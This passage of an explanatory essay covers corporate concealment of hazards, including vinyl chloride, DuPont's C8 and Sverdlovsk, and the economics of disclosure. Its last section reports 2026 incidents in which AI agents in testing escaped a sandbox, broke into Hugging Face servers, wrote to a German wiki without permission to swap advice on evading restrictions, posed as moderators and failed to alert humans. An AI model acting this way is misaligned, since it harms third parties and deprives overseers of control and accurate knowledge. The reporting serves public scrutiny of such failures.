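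The companies were quicker to protect themselves from customers' liability claims. Minutes of a January 1973 trade association meeting contrast the "limited commercial value" of aerosols with their "unlimited potential for product liability claims". At the July meeting, a NIOSH official mentioned a puzzling phone call from someone who could no longer buy vinyl chloride for spray cans. The men from Dow and Ethyl replied that their companies had stopped selling it for that use, and Best recorded no explanation. Federal agencies did not ask for a recall of about a hundred vinyl chloride sprays until 1974.

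### Four deaths at Louisville

Doctors diagnosed the first Louisville case of angiosarcoma of the liver in September 1967 and the second in May 1970. They treated a third man for cirrhosis for years before an autopsy in March 1973 revealed the cancer. A fourth fell ill in July 1973 and died on December 19; his doctors also blamed cirrhosis until the autopsy. Creech, Johnson and Block (1974) reported in *Angiosarcoma of the Liver Among Polyvinyl Chloride Workers* that all four had worked for at least 14 years in a section that employed about 270 people.

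The United States had about 25 cases a year. At that rate, a group of 270 people would have about one case every 30,000 years. Counting former workers and adjusting for the men's ages would change the figure somewhat, but chance could not plausibly produce four cases in just over six years.

Most accounts credit Creech, by then the plant's physician, and Maurice Johnson, Goodrich's director of environmental health, with making the connection. The University of Louisville's *UofL experts at the forefront of vinyl chloride health issues research* (2024) instead credits local surgeons who noticed the cluster and approached the plant's managers. Both may be right, since surgeons had operated on some of the men, but the university's account was written fifty years later.

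Goodrich wrote in *Progress in Vinyl Chloride Containment* (1975) that it discovered the deaths in January 1974. On January 16 Johnson told a doctor at Monsanto about two of the cases. Goodrich notified the government on January 22 and issued a press release about three deaths the next day. In February it told a customer that it had found the fourth, the man who died in 1968, in a later search of medical records.

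If the company's account is accurate, its disclosure delay was between six days and about three weeks. The company still told a competitor before it told the government. The detection delay was far longer, over six years from the first diagnosis, because for most of that time the cases were recorded in separate medical files.

### Why Goodrich told

The tumor's rarity largely explains how Goodrich recognized the cause. If vinyl chloride had given the same four men lung cancer, nobody would have thought it strange. Asbestos makers benefited for decades because lung cancer in their workers did not seem unusual. An attentive doctor mattered too, since even a rare tumor means little to someone who sees only one case. Johnson was well placed to interpret Creech's cases because he knew that the gas caused tumors in rats. In his previous job at Monsanto, he had sat on the trade association's planning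 group for vinyl chloride research.

But the rarity of the disease and a good doctor cannot explain why the company spoke up, because Creech had also found a cluster of a very rare disease in 1964, and Goodrich kept it quiet. If Creech's testimony about the first draft is right, he was already willing to see the cause named in 1967, so the company changed more than he did.

Conscience may have played a larger part the second time, because men had died, though deaths alone had not moved DuPont or Johns-Manville to speak. No document yet public shows how Goodrich's executives reached their decision, so there is no good way to check.

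It had also become much harder for Goodrich to keep the secret. In 1964 neither NIOSH nor OSHA existed. By January 1974 NIOSH knew that rats got tumors at 250 ppm and was planning to recommend a standard. Duffield had told it to expect publication late that year. Once Maltoni's liver tumors were in print, any pathologist who had seen one of the Louisville men could have made the link, and the company would have had to explain its silence. Disclosure is in a company's interest when the likely harm from being caught later exceeds the harm from speaking now, as Dow had argued in its memo ten months earlier. The evidence is circumstantial, but fear of being found out fits the change in Goodrich's behavior better than the other explanations do.

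### A forecast of ruin and a bill for $278 million

OSHA held a hearing in February 1974 and set an emergency ceiling of 50 ppm on April 5. Maltoni then reported tumors at 50 ppm as well. In May the agency proposed a limit of "no detectable level", according to OSHA's *Standard for Exposure to Vinyl Chloride*. The permanent standard, issued on October 4, allowed an average of 1 ppm over eight hours and 5 ppm over any period of up to 15 minutes.

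Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard Quotes* includes the claim by the industry's trade association that any limit below 50 ppm was "simply a requirement for liquidation of a major industry". Industry estimates ran as high as $90 billion in costs and 2 million lost jobs. The plastics makers sued and lost in January 1975. The Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* noted that the ruling dealt almost cursorily with whether they could comply.

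Manufacturers complied easily, at a cost that a 2000 analysis cited by Soffritti and colleagues put at $278 million. Comparing this with the $90 billion forecast is somewhat unfair, because that forecast included 2 million lost jobs and so must have assumed that plants would close. But an industry-sponsored study had put the cost of compliance alone at more than $25 billion, about ninety times the actual figure. Within a year, a large manufacturer had developed a closed process that kept nearly all the gas away from workers, and it licensed the process to competitors at a profit. Some of the error may have been honest, since regulators also struggle to predict new technology. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, later named this as one of the main weaknesses in OSHA's own forecasts.

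The industry was still not open about other cancers after Goodrich's announcement. The producers commissioned a study, which found that vinyl workers died at only 75% of the rate of all American men. It included many recent recruits, whose cancers would not have had time to appear, and it missed about three-quarters of the workers with the longest exposure. Joseph Wagoner, an independent investigator, tracked down more of the long-serving workers and counted 57% more cancer deaths than expected.

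### Was it a conspiracy?

Health/PAC Bulletin's *Disaster in Plastic* (1976) called the affair a cover-up two years after the announcement. Markowitz and Rosner could document it much better because a Louisiana lawyer representing a worker's widow had obtained hundreds of thousands of company papers through legal discovery. When Markowitz became an expert witness against chemical companies, the companies hired Philip Scranton, a business historian at Rutgers University, to criticize his and Rosner's book. They also subpoenaed five of the scholars who had reviewed it before publication.

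Scranton wrote 41 pages in which, according to The Nation, he objected that the book treated separate companies as a single "industry", quoted selectively and argued one side. He also accused Markowitz and Rosner of unethical conduct, partly because they had suggested reviewers and knew who the reviewers were. An officer of the American Historical Association told the magazine that he saw no violation of the association's standards. In History News Network's *The Chemical Industry's Attack on Historians*, Markowitz and Rosner answered that the companies were essentially claiming there was always a valid reason to doubt the evidence and wait for more. Both accounts come from people who opposed Scranton, so they may not represent his argument fairly.

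His complaint about the word "industry" is partly justified. Dow published its liver findings and in February 1973 urged customers to adopt a limit of 50 ppm, while Monsanto kept a 500 ppm limit at its Massachusetts plant until the government changed the rule. The July 1973 notes also show that the companies told NIOSH more than their critics acknowledge. But the companies signed an agreement to keep the cancer results secret, so it is hard to call their shared silence a coincidence.

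Claude Taylor, who had worked with vinyl chloride at the Massachusetts plant, died of liver cancer in 2000. His family sued Monsanto's suppliers and the trade association. Their claims included conspiracy, which Ponsor rejected as legally flawed and unsupported by the record. The appeals court agreed. It did not decide whether the association's safety sheet was misleading, but held that the suppliers had no duty to warn Taylor because his employer knew as much about the danger as they did. His supervisors testified that they first learned in early 1974 that the gas might cause cancer in people.

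## Why hiding can pay: the incentives of firms, managers and states

Goodrich kept quiet about a bone disease in 1964 and reported a liver cancer in 1974, most likely because the cancer would have been much harder to hide. On this explanation, a company stays silent when it expects that nobody will find out. Economists have studied such decisions since the 1970s, and their best-known result is that a company with something to hide shouldn't gain by staying silent.

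### Why silence should fail

Suppose three firms sell insulation that looks the same. If buyers could tell the rolls apart, they would pay $90 for the safest, $60 for the next and $30 for the most dangerous. They can't, but each firm knows how safe its own product is and can prove it at no cost. If all three firms keep quiet, buyers pay the average, $60. The safest firm can do better by publishing its test results and charging $90. Buyers then know that the two silent firms sell the worse products, which are worth $45 on average, so the middle firm publishes too and charges $60. Buyers can then work out that the remaining firm sells the most dangerous product, so they offer it $30, the same price it would get if it published.

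Economists call this "unraveling", and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. If it always worked, governments would never need to require disclosure. But *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind the result, several of them strong. For example, disclosure must be free, and buyers must draw the right conclusion from silence.

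Sellers also have to know how good their products are, and buyers have to know that sellers know this. But outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has any finding to disclose. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) raised this problem for managers who keep earnings forecasts from their shareholders. According to *With a Grain of Salt* (2023), its key insight was that managers who have information can pretend to have none. This works because a firm that never did a study can hardly prove that, even though it could prove the findings of a study it had done.

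In the insulation example, suppose that only half of all firms have tested their product, and buyers don't know which half. Firms with good or middling results publish them. The silent firms then include three untested firms for every one with a bad result, so buyers offer each silent firm $52.50. A firm hiding a bad result gets $22.50 more than its product is worth, at the expense of the untested firms. If buyers believed that nine firms in ten had tested, they would offer silent firms only $37.50. Hiding therefore works best when nobody expects the company to have looked for a hazard. In 1964, few people outside Goodrich would have thought to ask about its workers' fingertips.

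Unraveling can also stop when disclosure is costly. If proving that a roll is safe costs $20, the middle firm would keep only $40 by publishing, so it stays silent and collects $45. A company with bad news usually faces much larger costs, such as lawsuits and lost customers. But *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds that uncertainty about the cost of disclosure can lead firms to disclose bad news systematically.

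Unraveling also requires a firm with good news to disclose, and no asbestos maker had any. The makers all sold the same kind of mineral, and a company that advertised less dust would have told its customers that asbestos dust was dangerous. Dranove and Jin use this argument to explain why no cigarette maker wanted to discuss long-term harm, even if its own brand was less harmful than others.

Even when all the conditions hold, people may not be suspicious enough of silence. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested this on 324 people. A "sender" drew a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a "receiver" or withhold it, but couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. In theory, a receiver should treat silence as a 1.

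In one experiment, senders could show a number to receivers or hide it, and receivers had to guess any number they weren't shown. About 95% of senders with a 4 or a 5 showed it, but most of those with a 2 hid it. Hiding it benefited them because receivers guessed too high when they saw nothing. Players settled into the behavior that theory predicts only in a version where they switched roles and learned the true number after every round. Telling them late in the session how often people disclosed each number was not enough. An asbestos worker might wait thirty years to learn what his employer had hidden, and unlike the players, he might not know that anything was being withheld.

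### What a later exposure is worth today

If people don't punish silence, a producer mainly has to worry about whether and when someone will find out. Let D be the cost of disclosing now, including lost sales, claims and repairs. Let F be the cost if someone exposes the harm later, including any penalty for having hidden it. Let h be the yearly chance of exposure, and r the yearly rate at which the producer discounts future costs.

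Exposure could come next year or in forty years. Multiplying F by the chance of exposure in each future year, marking it down for the wait and adding up all the years gives F × h/(h + r). So hiding pays when:

D > F × h/(h + r)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that D is 100, F is 300 and r is 10%. Hiding then pays if the chance of exposure is below 5% a year. At 3%, the expected cost of exposure is 69, which is less than D, while at 10% it is 150. Because exposure takes 33 years on average at 3% a year, a company can gain by hiding a harm even though exposure is certain eventually and will cost three times as much as honesty.

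The formula is too simple because it treats F as fixed, when a hidden hazard usually goes on hurting people. If F grows by 5% a year, the expected cost at a 3% chance of exposure rises from 69 to more than 110, and hiding no longer pays. The growth in F matters most for slow diseases, where the number of victims can rise for decades before anyone files a claim.

Goodrich's change of behavior fits this arithmetic. If the chance of exposure had reached 50% a year by January 1974, the expected cost in the example would be 250. Executives don't necessarily do such sums, though, and some will tell the truth even when it costs them money.

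### DuPont and C8

*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) makes a similar calculation with real figures for DuPont's use of PFOA, a "forever chemical" that the company called C8. DuPont began using it in 1951 to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of it into the air, the Ohio River and landfills.

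Some of the earliest human evidence came from the plant's own workers. In 1978 a company doctor noted raised liver enzymes in their blood, a possible sign of liver damage. In 1981 DuPont's supplier, 3M, reported that rats exposed to C8 during pregnancy had young with deformed eyes and nostrils. DuPont then monitored seven pregnant women who worked with C8. It found the chemical in umbilical cord blood, and two of the seven babies had defects of the eyes and nostrils. Seven births are too few to prove much, but the rate was about 29%, and DuPont had suggested in its own guidelines that 20% would be alarming. The company moved women out of the unit and didn't tell the authorities or the neighbors why.

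In 1984 DuPont had employees quietly collect tap water from homes and public fountains near the plant, and found C8 in it. Senior executives met that May to choose between three options:

- Stop using C8. This would have put $100 million to $200 million a year in profits at risk. Shapira and Zingales value those profits at about $1.1 billion in 1984 money.
- Go on using it, but burn the waste. An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, which comes to $18.8 million in 1984 money.
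- Go on as before.

The medical and legal departments favored stopping. DuPont went on as before and more than doubled production.

It took decades for the bills to arrive:

| Year | What DuPont paid for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | West Virginia fine | $200,000 |
| 2005 | Settlement with residents over drinking water | $107 million |
| 2005 | Health study and medical monitoring for residents | about $350 million |
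| 2005 | Federal settlement over unreported findings | $16.5 million |
| 2017 | Settlement of about 3,500 lawsuits | $670 million |

These payments add up to more than $1.1 billion. But Shapira and Zingales discount them at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on safe government debt in 1984, and get a value of only about $100 million in 1984. An incinerator that costs $18.8 million is worth building to avoid a $100 million bill only if the chance of getting that bill is at least 19%. This 19% is the chance of ever getting caught, so it isn't comparable with the 5% a year in the invented example. If the payments had come ten years sooner, they would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and the break-even chance would have been 7.4%.

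Shapira and Zingales think DuPont's executives must have put their chance of getting caught below 19%, because catching them depended on four lucky events. A farmer named Tennant, whose cattle had died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill, used a family connection to find Robert Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and knew how to read their files. DuPont's managers and one of its lawyers had written unguarded emails without realizing that the company's servers kept them. West Virginia's highest court had just begun letting people sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Bilott's team spent settlement money on a health study of 65,000 people, which tied C8 to six diseases. If each event had an even chance, all four would happen only about 6% of the time.

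This argument is weaker than it looks, because it gives the odds of only one of the ways the hazard could have become public. For instance, a 3M employee had reported concerns about C8 to the regulator, and 3M then publicly announced that it would phase the chemical out. There is better evidence that companies in general expected to get away with silence. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency offered reduced penalties to firms that came forward with old findings about their chemicals. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined.

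It is also unclear how dangerous the executives thought C8 was. Shapira and Zingales rule out ignorance, partly because insiders called C8 the company's "number one legal issue". But they date that phrase to the 1980s in one place and to the early 1990s in another, and if the later date is right, it isn't evidence of what anyone expected in May 1984. The memo on the meeting recorded a consensus that C8 "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure". Shapira and Zingales say the memo left out key findings because knowledge was scattered around the company. If so, some people at the meeting may have believed the consensus.

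The calculation is about polluting, but polluting was a good bet only because outsiders didn't have DuPont's findings. Those findings stayed valuable even after the Tennants brought the first lawsuit. DuPont's own guideline for C8 in the community was 1 part per billion, but after the suit, DuPont and the state regulator set up a team that chose a limit of 150 parts per billion, which made the contamination look harmless. The head of the team destroyed her notes, but a court had her deleted files recovered, and they showed that she had first favored 1 part per billion. According to EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements*, the agency later required DuPont to provide clean water at progressively lower levels of contamination, down to 0.07 parts per billion.

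Not reporting had a small direct cost for DuPont. In December 2005, EPA (2005) announced that DuPont would pay $10.25 million and spend another $6.25 million on research and school science projects. Seven of the eight counts were for failing to report information about substantial risks, which DuPont had obtained between 1981 and 2004. EPA called it the largest civil administrative penalty in its history. DuPont settled "without any admission of liability" (ENR, *DuPont to Pay $10 Million Penalty in Settlement with EPA*). At the discount rate that Shapira and Zingales use, the $16.5 million total was worth about $2.3 million in 1984, when C8 was earning DuPont at least $100 million a year.

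### When the victims are employees

DuPont paid most of this money to its neighbors. An American company usually owes its own workers much less, because of a rule called exclusive remedy. An injured worker gets workers' compensation without having to prove that the employer was at fault, and in return can't sue the employer for damages. Compensation covers medical care and part of the lost wages, but not pain, and no jury can add punitive damages. Exclusive remedy therefore lowers F in the formula, and if F falls below D, hiding pays no matter how likely exposure is.

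But exclusive remedy also limits what a firm pays if it tells workers the truth, since they can still claim only the same limited amount. Its bigger effect is probably to make exposure less likely, because workers who can't sue can't use legal discovery to obtain the company's files. The asbestos letters came out because insulators, who worked for other firms, could sue the manufacturers. Some courts later let workers sue employers who had hidden an illness. In 1980 California's supreme court let a Johns-Manville worker sue over the worsening of his lung disease, which he blamed on the company's silence.

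DuPont took more care with its staff than with its neighbors, although the cap on workers' claims gave it a reason to do the opposite. It set very low exposure limits for employees and monitored them closely, while the record of the 1984 meeting includes no safe level for the community. Decency towards colleagues may explain some of this. But workers also knew that they handled C8 and who had exposed them to it, whereas the neighbors had never heard of the chemical. DuPont's conduct suggests that the risk of discovery can matter more than the size of each claim.

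Employers also need to keep their workers. Workers who know that a job is dangerous can leave or ask for more money, and at Bayway the lead work did pay better. Kenneth Smith advised against telling Johns-Manville's men about their asbestosis, partly to keep experienced workers. Shapira and Zingales cite research finding that companies' reputations suffer more when they wrong people they do business with than when they harm outsiders. Employees belong to the first group, so harming them could hurt recruitment more than polluting a river would. There is little direct evidence that executives hid harms to hold wages down, perhaps because few would put that motive in writing.

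Company doctors have a duty to their patients but are paid by their patients' employer. DuPont's chief medical officer warned the business side about the rat study in 1981, and his memos led to the 1984 meeting, where business executives overruled his department. At Goodrich, the medical director himself demanded silence. A doctor who wants to speak out may also have nowhere else nearby to work. One DuPont employee later explained his silence: "I wasn't about to go against the paycheck that supported my family."

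The managers who decide to hide a harm may have left by the time the company pays for it. In the invented example, hiding doesn't pay for a company that faces a 10% yearly chance of exposure, because the expected cost is 150. But suppose a manager has a one-in-five chance of leaving each year and cares only about what happens before leaving. For that manager, the expected cost drops below 80, so hiding pays.

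Of the 29 people on DuPont's board in 1984, 19 had died or retired by 2003, when the national press took up the story. Shapira and Zingales searched news databases for the executives who had sent or received the key documents, and found that reporters had linked only one of them to C8. He was Bruce Karrh, the chief medical officer, who had been on the losing side of the argument.

### Reasons not to look

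A company that expects a study to produce damaging findings can decide not to do it. In 1991 DuPont's scientists asked for money to study the effects of C8 exposure, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". Lawsuits give companies a reason to put off such research. To win punitive damages, plaintiffs suing DuPont had to show that it had consciously disregarded the danger. A company can't consciously disregard a danger it never learned about, so its own study could be the best evidence against it.

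A legal duty to disclose can also discourage testing. Suppose a firm doesn't know whether its product is safe. Buyers would pay $100 for a safe product and $20 for a harmful one. They think both are equally likely, so they pay $60. A test costs $5. If the law makes firms publish every result, buyers can infer that a silent firm hasn't tested, and they go on paying it $60. A firm that tests would get either $100 or $20, which also averages $60, so it would gain nothing for its $5. If the firm may hide bad results, testing is worth the $5, because the firm can charge $100 after a good result and, after a bad one, stay silent and take whatever buyers pay silent firms.

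*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) compares requiring firms to disclose product hazards with letting them choose. Mandatory disclosure is clearly better for information that firms already have. But firms gather more information when they are free to keep quiet, and society could be better off as a result. The same is true if firms have to pay for harm only when they were careless. Under strict liability, where firms pay for harm however careful they were, the two rules work equally well. Buyers who expect full compensation have no reason to pay less for a risky product, so firms don't mind disclosing the risk.

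An earlier paper by Shavell, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), used a different model and was more favorable to disclosure duties. It found that people who are free to keep quiet spend too much on gathering information, and that making sellers disclose is good for society. A test that only changes who gets the better of a sale is a waste of money. Losing a test that identifies a poison in a factory matters much more, because the result lets someone install a fan.

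The asbestos and vinyl chloride companies behaved much as Polinsky and Shavell would predict. Asbestos firms paid for Gardner's research, and European vinyl chloride producers helped pay for Maltoni's, on terms that let them hold back the results. If they had been required to publish everything, they might never have paid for the studies. Gardner's mouse study did nothing for workers while its results were unpublished, but Maltoni's rat study did eventually help bring about a much stricter exposure limit.

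It is hard to prove that a company deliberately avoided studying a hazard. Every firm leaves some hazards unstudied, usually because research costs money and nobody suspects a problem. The 1991 remark at DuPont is unusual because someone gave the reason for not investigating.

### States

Governments have different reasons to hide harms. Nobody could sue the Soviet military over the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, and it had no customers to lose. But admitting the leak would have exposed its banned weapons program, so D was very high. F was vague and probably not much higher. The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspectors, and a country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. State control of the press and hospital records kept the chance of exposure low.

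By 1992 Yeltsin had much less to lose by admitting the leak, because the government that had lied about it no longer existed and he could blame the KGB. Officers who had served in the weapons program still had a lot to lose, and some of them kept denying it. Like a company, a state is made up of people with their own careers to protect. If Meselson is right that the staff of Compound 19 hid the accident from Moscow, the first people to conceal it were employees afraid of their superiors.

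Sverdlovsk is close to the extreme of what a state can hide, because a democratic government faces opposition parties, a free press and, to some extent, its own courts.

### How long the silences lasted

In the table, "producer" means the firm or government that hid the harm, or the American companies in the case of the rat tumors.

| Harm | Producer knew by | Outsiders knew by | Delay | Who broke the silence |
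|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline: first death at Deepwater | September 1923 | October 1924 | 13 months | A medical examiner and reporters, after the deaths at Bayway |
| Asbestos: scarred lungs of Johns-Manville workers | 1949 | 1971 | 22 years | The company, which began telling the workers |
| Vinyl chloride: bone disease | 1964 | 1967 | 3 years | Goodrich's own researchers |
| Vinyl chloride: rat tumors at 250 ppm | January 1973 | April 1973 | 3 months | Maltoni, at a conference |
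| Vinyl chloride: deaths from liver cancer | January 1974 | January 1974 | Days to 3 weeks | Goodrich |
| Anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk | April 1979 | 1992 | 13 years | Yeltsin, then Meselson's team |
| C8: birth defects in workers' babies | 1981 | Early 2000s | About 20 years | Bilott, through legal discovery |

Some of these dates are debatable. American officials suspected a leak at Sverdlovsk by March 1980, and other doctors had described the bone disease a year before Goodrich noticed it. For the asbestos workers, the table gives the year the company began telling them their diagnoses. The public learned about the earlier policy only from testimony later in the 1970s.

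Companies stayed silent for long periods about harms that outsiders had little chance of connecting with them. Anthrax kills within weeks, but the Soviet state kept the cause of the Sverdlovsk deaths hidden by seizing the records and supplying another explanation. When outsiders broke a silence, they usually started with evidence that the producer didn't control. The medical examiner had a body, Selikoff had a union's membership records, Meselson's team had gravestones and Abramova's tissue samples, and Bilott's client had dead cattle.

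### The concealments nobody has found

The table includes only cases that eventually came to light, because hazards that are still secret can't be listed. Estimates based on known cases therefore overstate the chance of exposure. Suppose the true chance is 3% a year. After thirty years, 40% of the hidden harms would still be secret. The rest would have come out after about 13 years on average, and someone who saw only those cases might put the chance of exposure at nearly 8% a year. In the invented example, that person would wrongly conclude that hiding doesn't pay.

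Prompt disclosures are also missing from the known cases, because a company that finds a hazard, warns its workers and fixes the problem rarely ends up in court or in a history book. We can therefore use the known cases to study how concealment works, but not to estimate how common it is.

The documents are also a biased sample. Most of the famous ones became public because a lawyer searched thousands of pages for those that would persuade a jury. A memo in which a manager argued for caution and got his way would be of little use to a plaintiff. Shapira and Zingales reviewed thousands of DuPont papers, but they rely for much of their account on the memoir of Bilott, who spent twenty years suing the company. Even so, they found no clear evidence that DuPont's leaders consciously decided to harm anyone.

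The bias can also be in the opposite direction, because companies destroy documents. In 1994 DuPont numbered the copies of a memo on C8 and told the recipients to return them for shredding. One of its lawyers ran workshops for employees on what not to write down. DuPont's leading C8 toxicologist destroyed his evidence, and a judge ruled that jurors would be told to draw inferences against the company.

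## What AI developers reported about their own agents in 2026, and how late

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced that AI agents it was testing had broken into another company's computers. By mid-October it had listed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. By then, Anthropic, Meta and Google had also acknowledged that their models had got into other organizations' systems.

These harms are much easier to date than asbestosis, because computers log the time of each step. They also appear almost immediately, so if outsiders hear about an event months later, the delay must have come from detecting it, disclosing it or both. Most of the known dates concern OpenAI, which has published far more cases than its competitors, so its longer list isn't evidence that its agents behave worse.

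### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for companies and researchers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how the agents got in. In early July, OpenAI was running a hacking test, mainly on a research model that it never meant to release. It had turned off some safeguards to see what the model could do, and had put the agents in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The test was very hard, with 198 of its 898 tasks unsolved by any OpenAI model before July.

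Agents stuck on those tasks got onto the internet and searched for the answers. Between July 11 and 13, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the technical report OpenAI published with its summary on August 26.

Hugging Face noticed first and announced a security breach on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data. On July 19 an alert about OpenAI's internal systems set off an investigation. By July 20 OpenAI's staff had found the connection to the breach and told Hugging Face, and on July 21 OpenAI told the public.

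The detection delay was therefore about nine days and the disclosure delay one day. OpenAI did not conceal the break-in, though doing so would have been hard because Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers.

OpenAI was much slower to act on the signs that came before the break-in:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised inside OpenAI's software library. The team also saw agents reach the internet without permission.
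- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. The staff who responded traced it to a hacking test and found that its agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On July 5, after the agents had overloaded the library and crashed it, responders found that someone had taken administrator access. OpenAI shut the library down and told its manufacturer about the security flaw the next day. Hacking tests resumed on July 7.

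OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July 5 alert didn't know about the message board and didn't see the significance of the agents' messages. But its technical report shows that other staff had identified the board eight days earlier. Both statements can be true if word of the board never reached those leaders. The information was scattered around the company, much as the Louisville cancer cases were recorded in separate medical files. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signs "should have triggered an earlier response".

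OpenAI also had monitors that read the reasoning that models write down as they work, but it did not run them on this test. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

The full account of the early signs came out on August 26, three months after the first team saw them. There is no evidence that anyone decided to withhold them, so the delay doesn't meet the standard for concealment.

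Injured people in the factories often discussed their injuries with each other and went to a doctor, whereas the only witnesses in OpenAI's tests were often other agents. In a letter to OpenAI, Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, writes that about 1,200 agents used the message board and some 700 took part in the attack. Some agents refused to join in, but Casar writes that none of them alerted a human.

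### Thousands of messages on a German wiki

On September 4, Reuters reported that in May and June OpenAI agents had taken over DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki about programming that anyone can edit. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits, according to *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026). Thomas Larsen, one of the researchers who investigated the site, put the number of posts at about 18,000. The agents signed them with 3,700 different names, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*.

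The researchers' best guess is that OpenAI had given these agents the ordinary job of looking things up on the web within a time limit. OpenAI let them read web pages but not write on them. The agents found a way to write anyway, and used the wiki to swap answers and advice on getting around OpenAI's restrictions. Some posed as the site's moderators. They did not hide where they came from. They used names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and the site's public logs pointed to a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses.

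*OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a timeline. The agents first probed a wiki on May 11 and first managed to write on DseWiki on May 24. Their activity peaked between June 16 and 22, as the site's administrator deleted pages and the agents kept adding more. Visitors came from OpenAI's internet addresses on June 21 and 22, and the posting died out on June 22.

The volunteers who spent part of June deleting pages had clearly noticed the harm, although Stanciuc writes that nobody did until late August. Like the doctors who treated Union Carbide's customers for prostate trouble, they did not know its cause.

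Two researchers worked out the cause in late August: Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader. Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, says that nobody had tipped them off. They were searching the open web for signs of agents doing things they shouldn't. Mowshowitz reports that part of their method was to ask one of OpenAI's own models where it would look for such message boards.

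OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident the day after Reuters reported it and promised a framework for disclosing such cases (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*).

### What OpenAI knew about the wiki

The visits from OpenAI's addresses are the earliest evidence that someone at the company knew about the agents' posts. The posts stopped within a day of the visits, so somebody at OpenAI had probably found the wiki and cut the agents off. But the addresses don't identify the visitors, and the posting might have stopped because the training run ended.

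*OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Reuters also had unnamed employees as sources. They said that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees. As Nolan reports it, this denial doesn't address the claim about executives. Nobody outside Reuters can check who the employees are or what they were in a position to know, which weakens their claim.

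OpenAI's own statement is better evidence. The company did not say when it had learned of the wiki, but Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes its explanation that it had considered it "an instance of misalignment similar to the ones we'd shared". OpenAI had to know about the incident to compare it with its earlier disclosures, so the statement comes close to an admission that the company knew before the story broke and had decided that the incident didn't need a separate announcement.

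OpenAI said in its defense that it had treated the two incidents as different kinds of problem. It considered the Hugging Face break-in a security incident, so it followed the usual practice of telling the victim and the public. It saw the wiki as a case of misalignment, meaning that an AI system had acted against its developer's intentions, which it normally covered in its research and safety publications. It said that three of these publications had already mentioned early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such events.

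This defense has some merit. The agents at Hugging Face took private data, whereas those on the wiki mainly wasted some volunteers' time. OpenAI had also volunteered bad news before. In July it paused its use of an internal model and then described the model's problems in detail. Mowshowitz, who later accused the company of covering up the wiki incident, praised both decisions. But Stan objects that OpenAI published categories of risk while withholding specific incidents. Someone who read that agents sometimes used the internet in unintended ways would probably not have guessed that they had left thousands of messages on a stranger's website.

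### What OpenAI told Congress and the EU

The defense is harder to accept for OpenAI's dealings with Congress. Twenty-nine members of Congress wrote to the company about Hugging Face on August 10, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents*. They asked how many times its models had gained unauthorized internet access during training or testing. They also asked how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorized limits, and whether OpenAI had told anyone.

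In a footnote to its August 31 reply, OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but did not describe them or say how many there were. Casar complained about this on September 2, two days before Reuters revealed the wiki.

The footnote may not have been about the wiki, since OpenAI's technical report had already described other activity in May and June, on the message board inside its software library. OpenAI could also argue that the first question didn't cover the wiki agents, because they had permission to read the web. It would be harder to argue that the second question didn't cover them, unless OpenAI said that agents in training are not "internally deployed". Mowshowitz thinks another of the letter's questions clearly asked about such cases.

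The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when the report had arrived. If it came before September 4, OpenAI had told a regulator about an incident it was keeping from Congress and the public. If it came later, Reuters may have prompted it.

Outside investigators hadn't seen the wiki either. OpenAI had let three researchers examine the Hugging Face break-in, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from a similar group, Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the researchers said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the gaps they marked.

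The dates they could examine mattered more. Casar writes that they could examine only June 26 to July 13, a period that began four days after the wiki went quiet. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026), citing the New York Times, says they got data for only one week.

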